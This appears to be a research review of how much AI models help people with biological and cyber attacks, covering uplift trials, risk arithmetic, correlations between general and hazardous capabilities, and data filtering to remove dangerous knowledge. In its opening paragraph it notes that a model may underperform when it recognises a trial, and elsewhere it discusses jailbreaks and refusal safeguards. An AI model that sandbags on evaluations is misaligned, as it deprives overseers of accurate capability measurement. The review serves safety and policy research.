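A better model does not always help more. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results for three successive Anthropic models. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from about 35% for Claude Opus 4 to 38% for Opus 4.5 and 42% for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's trials, protocol scores were 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without a model, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These trials were small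 and had no confidence intervals, so the reversal could be due to chance. A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is in a trial.

The help also depends on what people can find without a model. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key paper for a virology exercise, models gave no measurable help. They also recorded participants' best guesses at regular intervals. On most of the other test sets, the scores of people using models improved over time, while the scores of people with only the internet hardly changed. If the models had only made searching faster, the internet-only group should have started to catch up. However, some of its members may have stopped trying.

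In the laboratory, people with models made fewer internet searches than the internet group. The models therefore seem to have partly replaced help that was already available, at least for cell culture, where many people succeeded without them.

### Asking for help and judging it

Novices may get little from a capable model because they don't know how to use it. The laboratory trial gives only limited support for this. Participants with access to models used them regularly, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. Those who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52), and earlier experience with language models did not significantly change how much the models helped (p = 0.12). However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the number of prompts or images is a poor measure of skill.

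Better evidence comes from computer attacks, where Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could solve challenges that almost everyone using models as advisers had failed to solve. The agents ran on newer models, but they also did much of the prompting that people had done themselves.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that correcting errors may account for more of the gain from language models than participants in their study realised. Participants most often named explanations (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% named error detection. Yet in a language model's analysis of their written responses, corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common among people with models. There was no significant change in how often participants explained or researched things independently. This evidence is tentative because the interval for the 37-point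 difference runs from 6 to 67 points, and the labels came from a language model.

A model could help more with a task when its user can quickly test its suggestions, even if it is right equally often on other tasks. A programmer can run a piece of code and see at once if it fails. In the cloning task, participants could have a finished product checked within 24 hours, but only after they had done the laboratory work, so they could lose days to a wrong answer at the planning stage.

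### How much physical work remains

The most obvious reason for smaller gains in the laboratory is that a chatbot can't do physical work. But more manual work didn't always mean less help. Models seemed to help more with cell culture than with cloning, and they gave novices little significant help with the computer attacks that Aguirre and colleagues studied, which needed no physical work.

Physical work probably matters more as a limit on future gains, because manual steps will make up more of the remaining work as models get better at planning. Hong and colleagues' trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real project would involve more physical work.

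### If every stage must succeed

Two simple models show how help at one stage affects a whole project. In one, the project succeeds only if every stage does, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

As a hypothetical example, suppose a person has a 50% chance of completing each of three easier stages and a 10% chance of completing the hardest one. Their chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1.25%.

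| Change | Overall chance | Multiple of the starting chance |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.25% | 1 |
| Hardest stage rises from 10% to 20% | 2.5% | 2 |
| Three easier stages rise from 50% to 90% | 7.3% | 5.8 |
| Three easier stages become certain | 10% | 8 |
| Hardest stage becomes certain | 12.5% | 10 |

Raising the chance of success at an easier stage from 50% to 90% multiplies the overall chance by 1.8. Doing this at three stages multiplies it by 5.8, while doubling the chance at the hardest stage only doubles it. These multiples are the same however hard the hardest stage is.

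The hardest stage still limits the overall chance of success to 10%, even with perfect help on everything else. Help with planning can nonetheless produce a large relative increase, so people who say it hardly matters while a bottleneck remains are right only that the final probability stays low. Both the final probability and the relative increase matter for risk. If the chance rises from 1.25% to 7.3%, most attempts still fail, but if many people try, nearly six times as many succeed.

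### If time is the limit

The other model assumes that people will finish eventually and asks how long they take. Stages now add up instead of multiplying. If a stage takes a share *f* of the total time and a model makes it *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If planning takes 20% of the time on a task and becomes ten times as fast, the whole task becomes about 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.02)). Instant planning would raise this only to 1.25. Doubling the speed of the other 80% instead would make the task 1.67 times as fast.

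The two models give different results for easy stages because they describe different kinds of help. In the multiplication model, better planning reduces failures, and any failure ends the project. In the time model, it reduces waiting, so it saves little in a stage that is already short. The multiplication model fits the cloning task better because a wrong choice at the start made success impossible. The time model fits software better, since Demirer and colleagues found that much faster coding led to only a small rise in releases.

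Many projects involve both, because people can try again until they run out of time. Suppose that one attempt takes 50 days, including ten days of planning, and has a 10% chance of success. In 250 days, a person can make five attempts, with a 41% chance that at least one succeeds. If a model cuts planning from ten days to one, there is time for six attempts, and the chance rises to 47%. If the model instead improves the plan enough to double each attempt's chance of success, five attempts give a 67% chance, so in this example a better plan helps far more than faster planning.

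### What the multiplication assumes

Multiplying the average success rate at each stage assumes that people who pass one stage are no more likely than others to pass the next. In practice, the same capable people tend to do well throughout, so more of the internet group completed the core laboratory sequence than this multiplication would predict.

If each probability is the chance of passing a stage among people who have passed all the earlier ones, multiplying them gives the exact chance of passing every stage, even if the stages aren't independent. But these probabilities can change when a model helps more people through the early stages, because the additional people may be less capable than those who would have passed without help.

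In the invented example, 12.5% of people pass the three easier stages without a model and 73% pass them with one. The overall chance of 7.3% assumes that people who pass those stages only with the model's help have the same 10% chance at the hardest stage as people who pass without it. If they have only a 5% chance, the overall figure is 4.3%. If they have no chance, it stays at 1.25%, however much the model helps with the easier stages.

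This could explain why people who used models in the laboratory trial got further through most tasks but didn't finish the core sequence more often. The trial can't confirm this, partly because not every task in the core sequence depended on the one before it. Hong and colleagues supplied the DNA for virus production, so people could attempt that task even if their own cloning had failed.

### Models of cyber and biological risk

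Anterola and colleagues use the multiplication model to compare computer attacks with biological ones. They define expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. They break the chance of success into stages.

For biology they use six stages. Lack of information is the main barrier only in the first, while the later ones depend mainly on physical work, unwritten skill or getting past institutional controls. They judge that AI already helps greatly with information and substantially, and increasingly, with design, but that its measured effect on the whole process remains low and uncertain. They conclude that large gains at the early stages may not raise the overall chance of success much while the later stages remain very difficult. The arithmetic above shows that this is true of the absolute chance, but a very small chance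 can still become several times larger.

They also give two reasons not to rely too much on the difficult stages. One is that laboratory automation and specialised design software may weaken physical barriers. The other is that people can sometimes get through a stage in more than one way. In that case, counting only one route overstates how much protection the stage provides. If three independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. In the invented example, this would raise the overall chance from 1.25% to 3.4%.

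Anterola and colleagues can draw on tests that cover a whole computer attack. They report that Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company attack in six of ten attempts, up from three in the first evaluation. They found no test of biological attacks that covers the whole process, leaves room for higher scores, and has been validated by outsiders. Researchers can also check cyber estimates against records of real incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for this. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a capability threshold for cyber, but for biology they only describe the evidence that a threshold would need.

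This is good evidence that cyber risk is easier to measure, but weaker evidence that uplift is larger in cyber, because the AISI test measures what an agent can do alone and the numbers in the risk model are Anterola and colleagues' own estimates. They estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in extra harm, 73% of it from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing. They describe that split as a modelling choice, and they leave out any help that AI gives defenders. The split still illustrates how a model could do great harm by making simple attacks more numerous, without making difficult ones much more likely to succeed.

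The cyber part of their work builds on the same nine attack scenarios as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, so the two papers are not independent. Murray and colleagues modelled each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage from each success. They divided the chance of success into up to 14 kinds of step and estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on cyber tests.

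In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated harm. The increase was not consistently larger for low-skilled or high-skilled attackers, and no single factor accounted for most of it. The largest effects on the chance of success tended to be at a few steps, such as gaining initial access and running malicious code, but the pattern varied between scenarios. On these estimates, uplift differs considerably between tasks even within cyber.

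The estimates rest on judgement, however. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effects of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed their answers and revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed the results. The simulated experts also assessed the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'.

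Some of the differences between scenarios may come from the method. In two scenarios, AI appeared to reduce harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the fact that these experts tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

To save time, Murray and colleagues also did not ask about steps at which attackers already had at least an 85% chance of success. Making one such step certain would raise the overall chance of success by at most 18%, but making three certain could raise it by up to 63%, so leaving out easy steps could hide a meaningful part of the uplift. They asked for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before. Multiplying these chances gives the exact overall chance only if passing a step means having passed all the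 earlier ones. They recommend using the results for broad comparisons and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### How safeguards can look like domain differences

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's capabilities. They suggest that future work could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets such access. If that chance differs between domains, a model with equal knowledge of two domains can still provide more uplift in one than in the other.

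Suppose that people succeed 10% of the time without a model and 30% of the time with its full help, in both chemistry and biology. Suppose also that the model refuses 10% of the chemistry users and 70% of the biology users, and that those users do no better than they would alone. The measured gains would then be 18 percentage points in chemistry and 6 in biology. A study that did not account for refusals would find three times as much uplift in chemistry, even though the model's full help is equally useful in both fields.

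Developers have reasons to restrict some domains more than others. In the policies that Anterola and colleagues compare, Anthropic and OpenAI set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, while Google's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for computer attacks. A policy is only an indirect sign of what a model will refuse, and the main uplift studies do not report comparable refusal rates across several domains, so it is unknown how much refusals contribute to the variation in help.

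Refusals can also distort tests of models working alone. When Zhang and colleagues gave four models the long virology exercise, they scored every refusal as zero. This scoring is reasonable for measuring what a user would get, but it doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that doesn't know the answer.

Wrong answers are even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues argue that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, because users don't notice that the answers are misleading. If a developer trained a model to answer this way in one domain, researchers reading the conversations could easily mistake the safeguard for a lack of knowledge.

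Safeguards also complicate the comparison between laboratory work and computer attacks. Refusals were common in the computer-attack trial by Aguirre and colleagues, whereas Hong and colleagues studied laboratory work with the safety classifiers switched off. This difference may have made uplift in computer attacks look smaller, relative to biology, than it would have under equal conditions.

If researchers tested each domain with safeguards on and off, a difference between domains that appeared only with safeguards on would come from the developer's choices rather than the model's knowledge.

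### Domain or kind of task?

No study has tested several kinds of task in several domains with the same people, model and safeguards, so nobody can yet calculate what share of the variation comes from each source. But the available comparisons suggest that the main source is the kind of task.

Within biology, the technically trained participants in Zhang and colleagues' study gained 61 points on one coding task but showed no measurable gain on the long virology exercise. The groups were small, but no study that compared similar tasks has clearly shown even a modest difference in uplift between dangerous domains, or between dangerous and ordinary biology.

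Domains still matter because they contain different mixtures of tasks. Gupta and colleagues divided chemical and biological attacks into eight stages but radiological ones into seven. If each stage had an 80% chance of success, an eight-stage attack would succeed 17% of the time and a seven-stage attack 21%, even if the model helped equally with every stage. Domains also differ in how much physical work they require and how quickly mistakes become visible. These differences can make uplift larger in one domain than in another, even if the model isn't especially knowledgeable about either.

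If the domain itself affects how much a model helps, the most likely reason is that useful information is easier to find in some domains than in others. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the key sources in two domains, such as chemical and radiological planning, and then comparing the uplift in each. If the gap in uplift disappeared, the difficulty of finding information would have caused it. A gap that remained with safeguards off and similar tasks would be much stronger evidence for domain-specific uplift than any study so far.

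## Do models improve in all domains together?

A new model from a leading developer usually beats the previous one in almost every subject. If knowledge of pathogens or computer attacks rises along with useful skills, each better general model will also be more dangerous unless its developer acts to prevent it. Researchers have used tables of models' test scores to study whether abilities improve together and, separately, whether a developer could hold back a single domain. The models work alone on these tests, so the scores do not measure uplift, which is how much a model helps a person.

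### How researchers extract a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability explains this. Psychologists now study such patterns with factor analysis and principal component analysis, related methods that summarise many test scores with a few numbers. AI researchers apply these methods to models by treating each model as a test-taker.

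Suppose four models take tests in biology, chemistry and software, with these invented scores:

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Software | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 20 | −1.8 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 40 | −1.3 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 1.3 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 | 1.8 |

Principal component analysis produces the last column in three steps:

1. Put the tests on the same scale. Each test here has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 22.4, so model D's 80 in biology becomes (80 − 50) ÷ 22.4 = 1.34.
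2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests, which is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. It is 0.8 between biology and each of the other tests, and 0.6 between chemistry and software.
3. Find the weights that make the weighted sum of the scores vary as much as possible between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variation. Here the weights are 0.61 for biology and 0.56 each for chemistry and software.

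Model D's general score is therefore 0.61 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 1.34 + 0.56 × 0.45, or 1.8. This weighted sum is the first principal component. Its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 2.47. The three rescaled tests each have a variance of 1, for a total of 3, so the component explains 2.47 ÷ 3, or 82%, of the total variance.

All three weights are positive, so models with a high general score tend to do well on every test. Researchers call this pattern a general factor. Most of the remaining 18% comes from differences between chemistry and software scores. For example, model C beats model D at software despite having a lower general score.

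The first component can explain a large share even when the tests agree only moderately. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with one another, its share is:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*

With 12 tests and a correlation of only 0.5, the share is already 54%.

Factor analysis, by contrast, models only the variation that tests share, so percentages of this common variance are not directly comparable with percentages of total variance.

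### How much the general factor explains

Recent estimates of how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single factor explains range from about half to 90%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one capability score. Its *Methodology* explains that the index estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that this single number predicts models' scores very well. In a principal component analysis of the underlying data, the first component captured about half of the variance.

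Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a share of 90%, but for only 19 models and five tests, which were limited to knowledge, mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's data also covered vision and computer use, and Epoch had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% for 156 models on ten tests.

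Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, set out hypotheses in advance and then analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. The data covered 12 tests and 96 model configurations, with a model that has two reasoning settings counted as two configurations. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, equivalent to 9.53 of the 12 tests. Zhu also compared each component with a threshold based on random numbers in a table of the same size. The first component was far above its threshold of 1.79 tests. The second explained less than one test's worth of variance and fell below its threshold, so by this rule there was only one factor.

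Epoch AI found a second component, of borderline significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60. These counts differ partly because researchers use different rules for deciding which factors to keep.

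A single number still predicts a model's scores well. Zhu hid the scores from one test of professional or agentic work at a time and predicted them from the other tests. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and three factors explained 81%. Three factors did better than the average with the statistical methods that predicted best, but did worse than the average with some other methods. There seems to be only a little structure beyond general capability.

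### How much of it is the passage of time?

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that correlations tend to be higher when the models come from a wide range of dates. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores in different domains tend to rise together over time. Similarly, children's height and vocabulary are strongly correlated across a whole school because both increase with age, but the correlation is much weaker among children of the same age.

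In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every test, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this 14.9-point fall is very uncertain (95% interval −5.3 to 32.7), and it was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each model only once. Zhu's rule still gave only one factor after the adjustment.

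Krakauer compared models from different periods on four tests. The first principal component explained 92% of the variance in scores among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialise models in reasoning. He suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but calls the results provisional. With only four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variance even if the tests are unrelated, so 64% is weak evidence of a change. Zhu's larger and later dataset, which mixes release dates, still has a dominant general factor.

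### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely dangerous knowledge follows general capability. The researchers were concerned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, so they compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with a general capability score. They calculated this score as in the example above, from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance in test scores among 26 chat models.

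One of the safety benchmarks, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Ren and colleagues scored it in reverse, so that a model that knew less counted as safer. The rank correlations with general capability were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for computer security, so more capable models tended to have more hazardous knowledge in all three domains. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the more capable of two randomly chosen models would have more hazardous knowledge about 80% to 85% of the time.

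For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. A score that combines 12 tests contains less random error than a single test, so other tests tend to correlate with it more strongly. The comparison therefore does not show that hazardous knowledge follows general capability more closely than ordinary skills do.

The models in this study are now old and differed greatly in ability. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and the strongest included Llama 3 70B. The correlation could be weaker among today's leading models, which are much closer in ability. WMDP also leaves out radiological and nuclear planning, so the result doesn't cover the domain in which Gupta and colleagues found uplift.

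Later results are consistent with this finding but do not repeat the analysis. Scores on dangerous or dual-use tests in biology, chemistry and computer security have all risen as general models have improved. Models still differ widely, however. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that about 30 leading models were generally 50% accurate on 600 dual-use chemistry questions, while the best reached about 67%. Comparing these scores with the same models' general capability would show whether the link that Ren and colleagues found still holds.

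Resistance to misuse does not improve in the same way. Ren and colleagues also tested how well models withstood jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their refusals. More capable models tended to do slightly worse, with correlations between capability and resistance from −0.28 to −0.43. AISI later found that models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. Developers therefore have to work on safeguards separately, whereas hazardous knowledge tends to come with general progress.

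### Where progress has been uneven

Even with a strong general factor, models can reach an important level in one domain well before another. In AISI's tests, models first beat biologists with doctorates on open-ended biology questions at the start of 2024. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than these experts, with about 61% of the available marks against the experts' 38%. AISI describes performance in chemistry as "quickly catching up".

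Some of this gap may arise because the chemists set a higher baseline, scoring 48% on their own test. A model that scored 55% in both subjects would be 45% above the biology baseline but only 15% above the chemistry one. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, so the margins are a poor measure of how much better a model is at biology than at chemistry.

The timing also varied between kinds of task. Models first outperformed experts at troubleshooting experiments from written descriptions in mid-2024, but did not do so from images until mid-2025.

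Time horizons allow a more direct comparison because they measure every domain in the same unit, the time a human expert would need. AISI found that the horizon for computer-security tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months. AISI adds that METR has found that horizons are also lengthening in many domains, including mathematics, competitive programming and using a computer by looking at the screen, and that doubling times are similar across domains.

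Similar growth rates can still leave large differences in ability. If the horizon in one domain is a tenth of that in another, and both double every eight months, the weaker domain will need about 3.3 doublings, or 27 months, to reach the stronger one's current level. A developer who finds a model weak in one dangerous domain may therefore have some time to prepare, but should not expect the weakness to last.

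Models have continued to improve at computer security since AISI published these figures. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed AISI's hardest cyberattack test, which imitates the network of a company doing commercial research. AISI had spent five months building and preparing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. The result shows how fast models are improving in this domain, but finding out whether they are improving faster than in other domains would require testing the same models on equally hard tasks in chemistry or biology.

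### A model specialised in life science

Developers can also make progress uneven on purpose. In *LifeSciBench*, Liu, Ho and colleagues compared GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for life science, with four general models. The 750 research tasks, written by 173 scientists, included interpreting data, designing experiments and explaining results. Each task had its own marking scheme, with 25 criteria on average, and a model passed if its answer earned at least 70% of the points.

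| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 depended heavily on the kind of task. It scored about 8 to 9 percentage points higher on explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and checking results, but only 0.1 points higher on constructing exact outputs, such as genetic sequences in a required format. Its lead in pass rate was 15 points on text-only tasks but only 6 points on tasks that came with files or links. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third on average but had the highest score outright on 214 tasks.

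These results suggest that a developer can build a model that outperforms its general models in one field. But OpenAI created both the benchmark and the winning model, and the benchmark covers only life science. If GPT-Rosalind also led by a similar margin in law or physics, it would be a better general model. Liu and colleagues would need to test all five models in other fields to show that the gain was specific to life science. Even that would not show that a developer could lower performance in one field as selectively as it had raised it.

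### Can skills rise together and still be separable?

Given the general factor, a model that is much better overall will probably also be better at dangerous tasks, even if its developer did not train it for them. A large rise in general capability is therefore a good reason to repeat tests for dangerous capabilities, including in domains where earlier models did badly.

Models' scores in different domains may be correlated, but this is weak evidence that useful and dangerous skills are inseparable inside one model. Suppose a model's biology score depends only on how much biology text it was trained on, and its software score only on how much code. If developers with more money train their models on more of both, the two scores could be perfectly correlated across models. But a developer who left out the biology text would lower the biology score without affecting the software score.

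Epoch AI calls the two possible explanations for models improving across domains together "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, a single ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only make the model better or worse at everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

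Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models became very good at agentic coding without becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, since they would need less of it if every skill improved together. But this spending is not conclusive, because training on specialised data could also improve performance on other tasks.

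Zhu's data allow a rough check on whether the size of training runs explains the correlation. In a subset of 58 models, adjusting for release date alone reduced the general factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and training compute (the amount of calculation used) reduced it by only 9.3 points. This gives no sign that differences in compute explain the correlation that remains after adjusting for date. But later models tend to be larger, so adjusting for date already removes much of the effect of size. Compute is also an imperfect measure of how many subjects a model's training data covered.

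Both explanations are probably right for different parts of a task. Almost every field benefits from the ability to follow a long argument or recover from an error, but detailed facts about a particular pathogen are useful in very few. If so, developers could restrict specialised biological knowledge more easily than the programming skill that makes a model useful for computer attacks. Experiments that remove one domain's knowledge can test this much more directly than correlations, because they change one part of a model and measure what else it loses.

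## Can dangerous knowledge be taken out of a model without losing useful knowledge?

Researchers have tried to remove one subject from a model and keep the rest by leaving documents or single words out of the training data, by confining the subject to a part of the model that they can delete, and by altering the model after training. In small models, the methods used during training can greatly reduce knowledge of the chosen subject with little effect on general performance. They do more harm to performance on related subjects. There is much less evidence on removing skill at computer attacks than on removing factual knowledge.

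None of these methods can separate two uses of the same fact. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker both need to know how a virus spreads, a model without that knowledge can't help either of them with it. The experiments test only whether a model can lose one subject while keeping others.

### How researchers measure what a model has lost

A good experiment measures what the model knows about the target subject, closely related subjects and everything else. For the target, many researchers use WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge that Ren and colleagues compared with general capability. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it in 2024 with a method for removing such knowledge. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions cover dual-use knowledge that is harmless in itself, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon.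 For general knowledge, researchers often use MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

Very small models do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge whether or not they have that knowledge, so researchers also measure a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next word of a text. If its loss rises on virology papers but not on other text, the model has probably lost knowledge of virology.

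Loss figures mean little by themselves, so Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, convert them into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ the ordinary model's full training

A ratio of 1 means the altered model is as good as the ordinary one, and 0.5 means it is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training. Models improve more and more slowly as they train, so the gap in knowledge at a ratio of 0.5 is smaller than it sounds.

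### Leaving out whole documents

The simplest method is to find documents about the dangerous subject and drop them before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for hazardous biology in three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. A program searched all the training data for these terms. It kept the documents with too few of them to raise suspicion, which were about 92% of the total.
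3. A classifier, trained on examples that experts and a language model had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to drop.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their strongest filter skipped the third step and dropped every suspicious document. This removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final stage and dropped about 5% of that stage's documents.

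The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Filtering reduced this kind of knowledge about as well as the best methods for altering a finished model, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They chose to drop too much rather than too little. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), this kind of filter catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The harmless documents it drops are probably mostly about biology and medicine, because documents on those subjects contain words such as "pathogen".

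Anthropic tried a similar method on text about CBRN weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat guessing. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology.

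The filtered model therefore kept two thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means it knew about 12% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% means it knew about 8%. The result doesn't show whether filtering would work for radiological and nuclear knowledge, which WMDP doesn't test.

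Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score was a poor guide to how well it worked as a filter. They tested several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The one that scored best needed too much compute to run on all the training data, so they used it to double-check what a less demanding classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the less demanding classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest that the test scores were a poor guide because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

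Developers already filter training data, but they publish little about how well it works. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies hide the details for competitive reasons and over copyright worries.

### Leaving out single words

An otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous paragraph, and a filter for whole documents must keep or drop the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content as a stand-in for dangerous content and checked whether the models kept their knowledge of biology.

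The researchers first labelled the medical tokens in a sample of documents, using patterns of activity inside an existing language model. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to find medical tokens in all the training data. In one version, the new model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never received it at all.

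The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with blanks predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing to about one thirtieth.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. In free-form answers to patients' questions, token filtering cut correctness to at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's level. Biology scores fell slightly, but scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects did not change.

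Rathi and Radford also trained a series of models with 521 million parameters, filtering out between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents. But when they added errors to a good classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A stricter filter can make up for a poor classifier in large enough models, but it lowers performance on everything else.

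A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered from its training data. After training on examples of refusals, the model trained with blanks refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered models seem to have learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. They were bad at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train such a model to treat different parts of a removed subject differently.

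### Confining knowledge to a part that can be deleted

Filters miss some dangerous text, and the model learns from whatever they miss. Shilov and colleagues tried to make a model store a subject in one small part of itself, so that they could delete the part after training. Their method works as follows:

1. Reserve a small share of the parameters in each layer for the target subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as the target subject, update only the reserved parameters.
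3. When it trains on text known to be harmless, switch the reserved parameters off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. Train normally on all other text, which may contain some of the target subject that nobody has labelled.
5. After training, set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method can work even when some labels are missing. Once the reserved part of the model contains some knowledge of the subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject also mostly changes that part.

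Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model with 64 million parameters predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about one million Spanish tokens. Larger models kept less of the unlabelled Spanish than smaller ones, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

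They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than models trained on filtered articles. The model also learned more slowly, which was equivalent to wasting 5% or 6% of the computing. These tests measured only how well the models predicted text. The Spanish language and encyclopedia-level biology are also very different from the specialised knowledge that developers want to remove.

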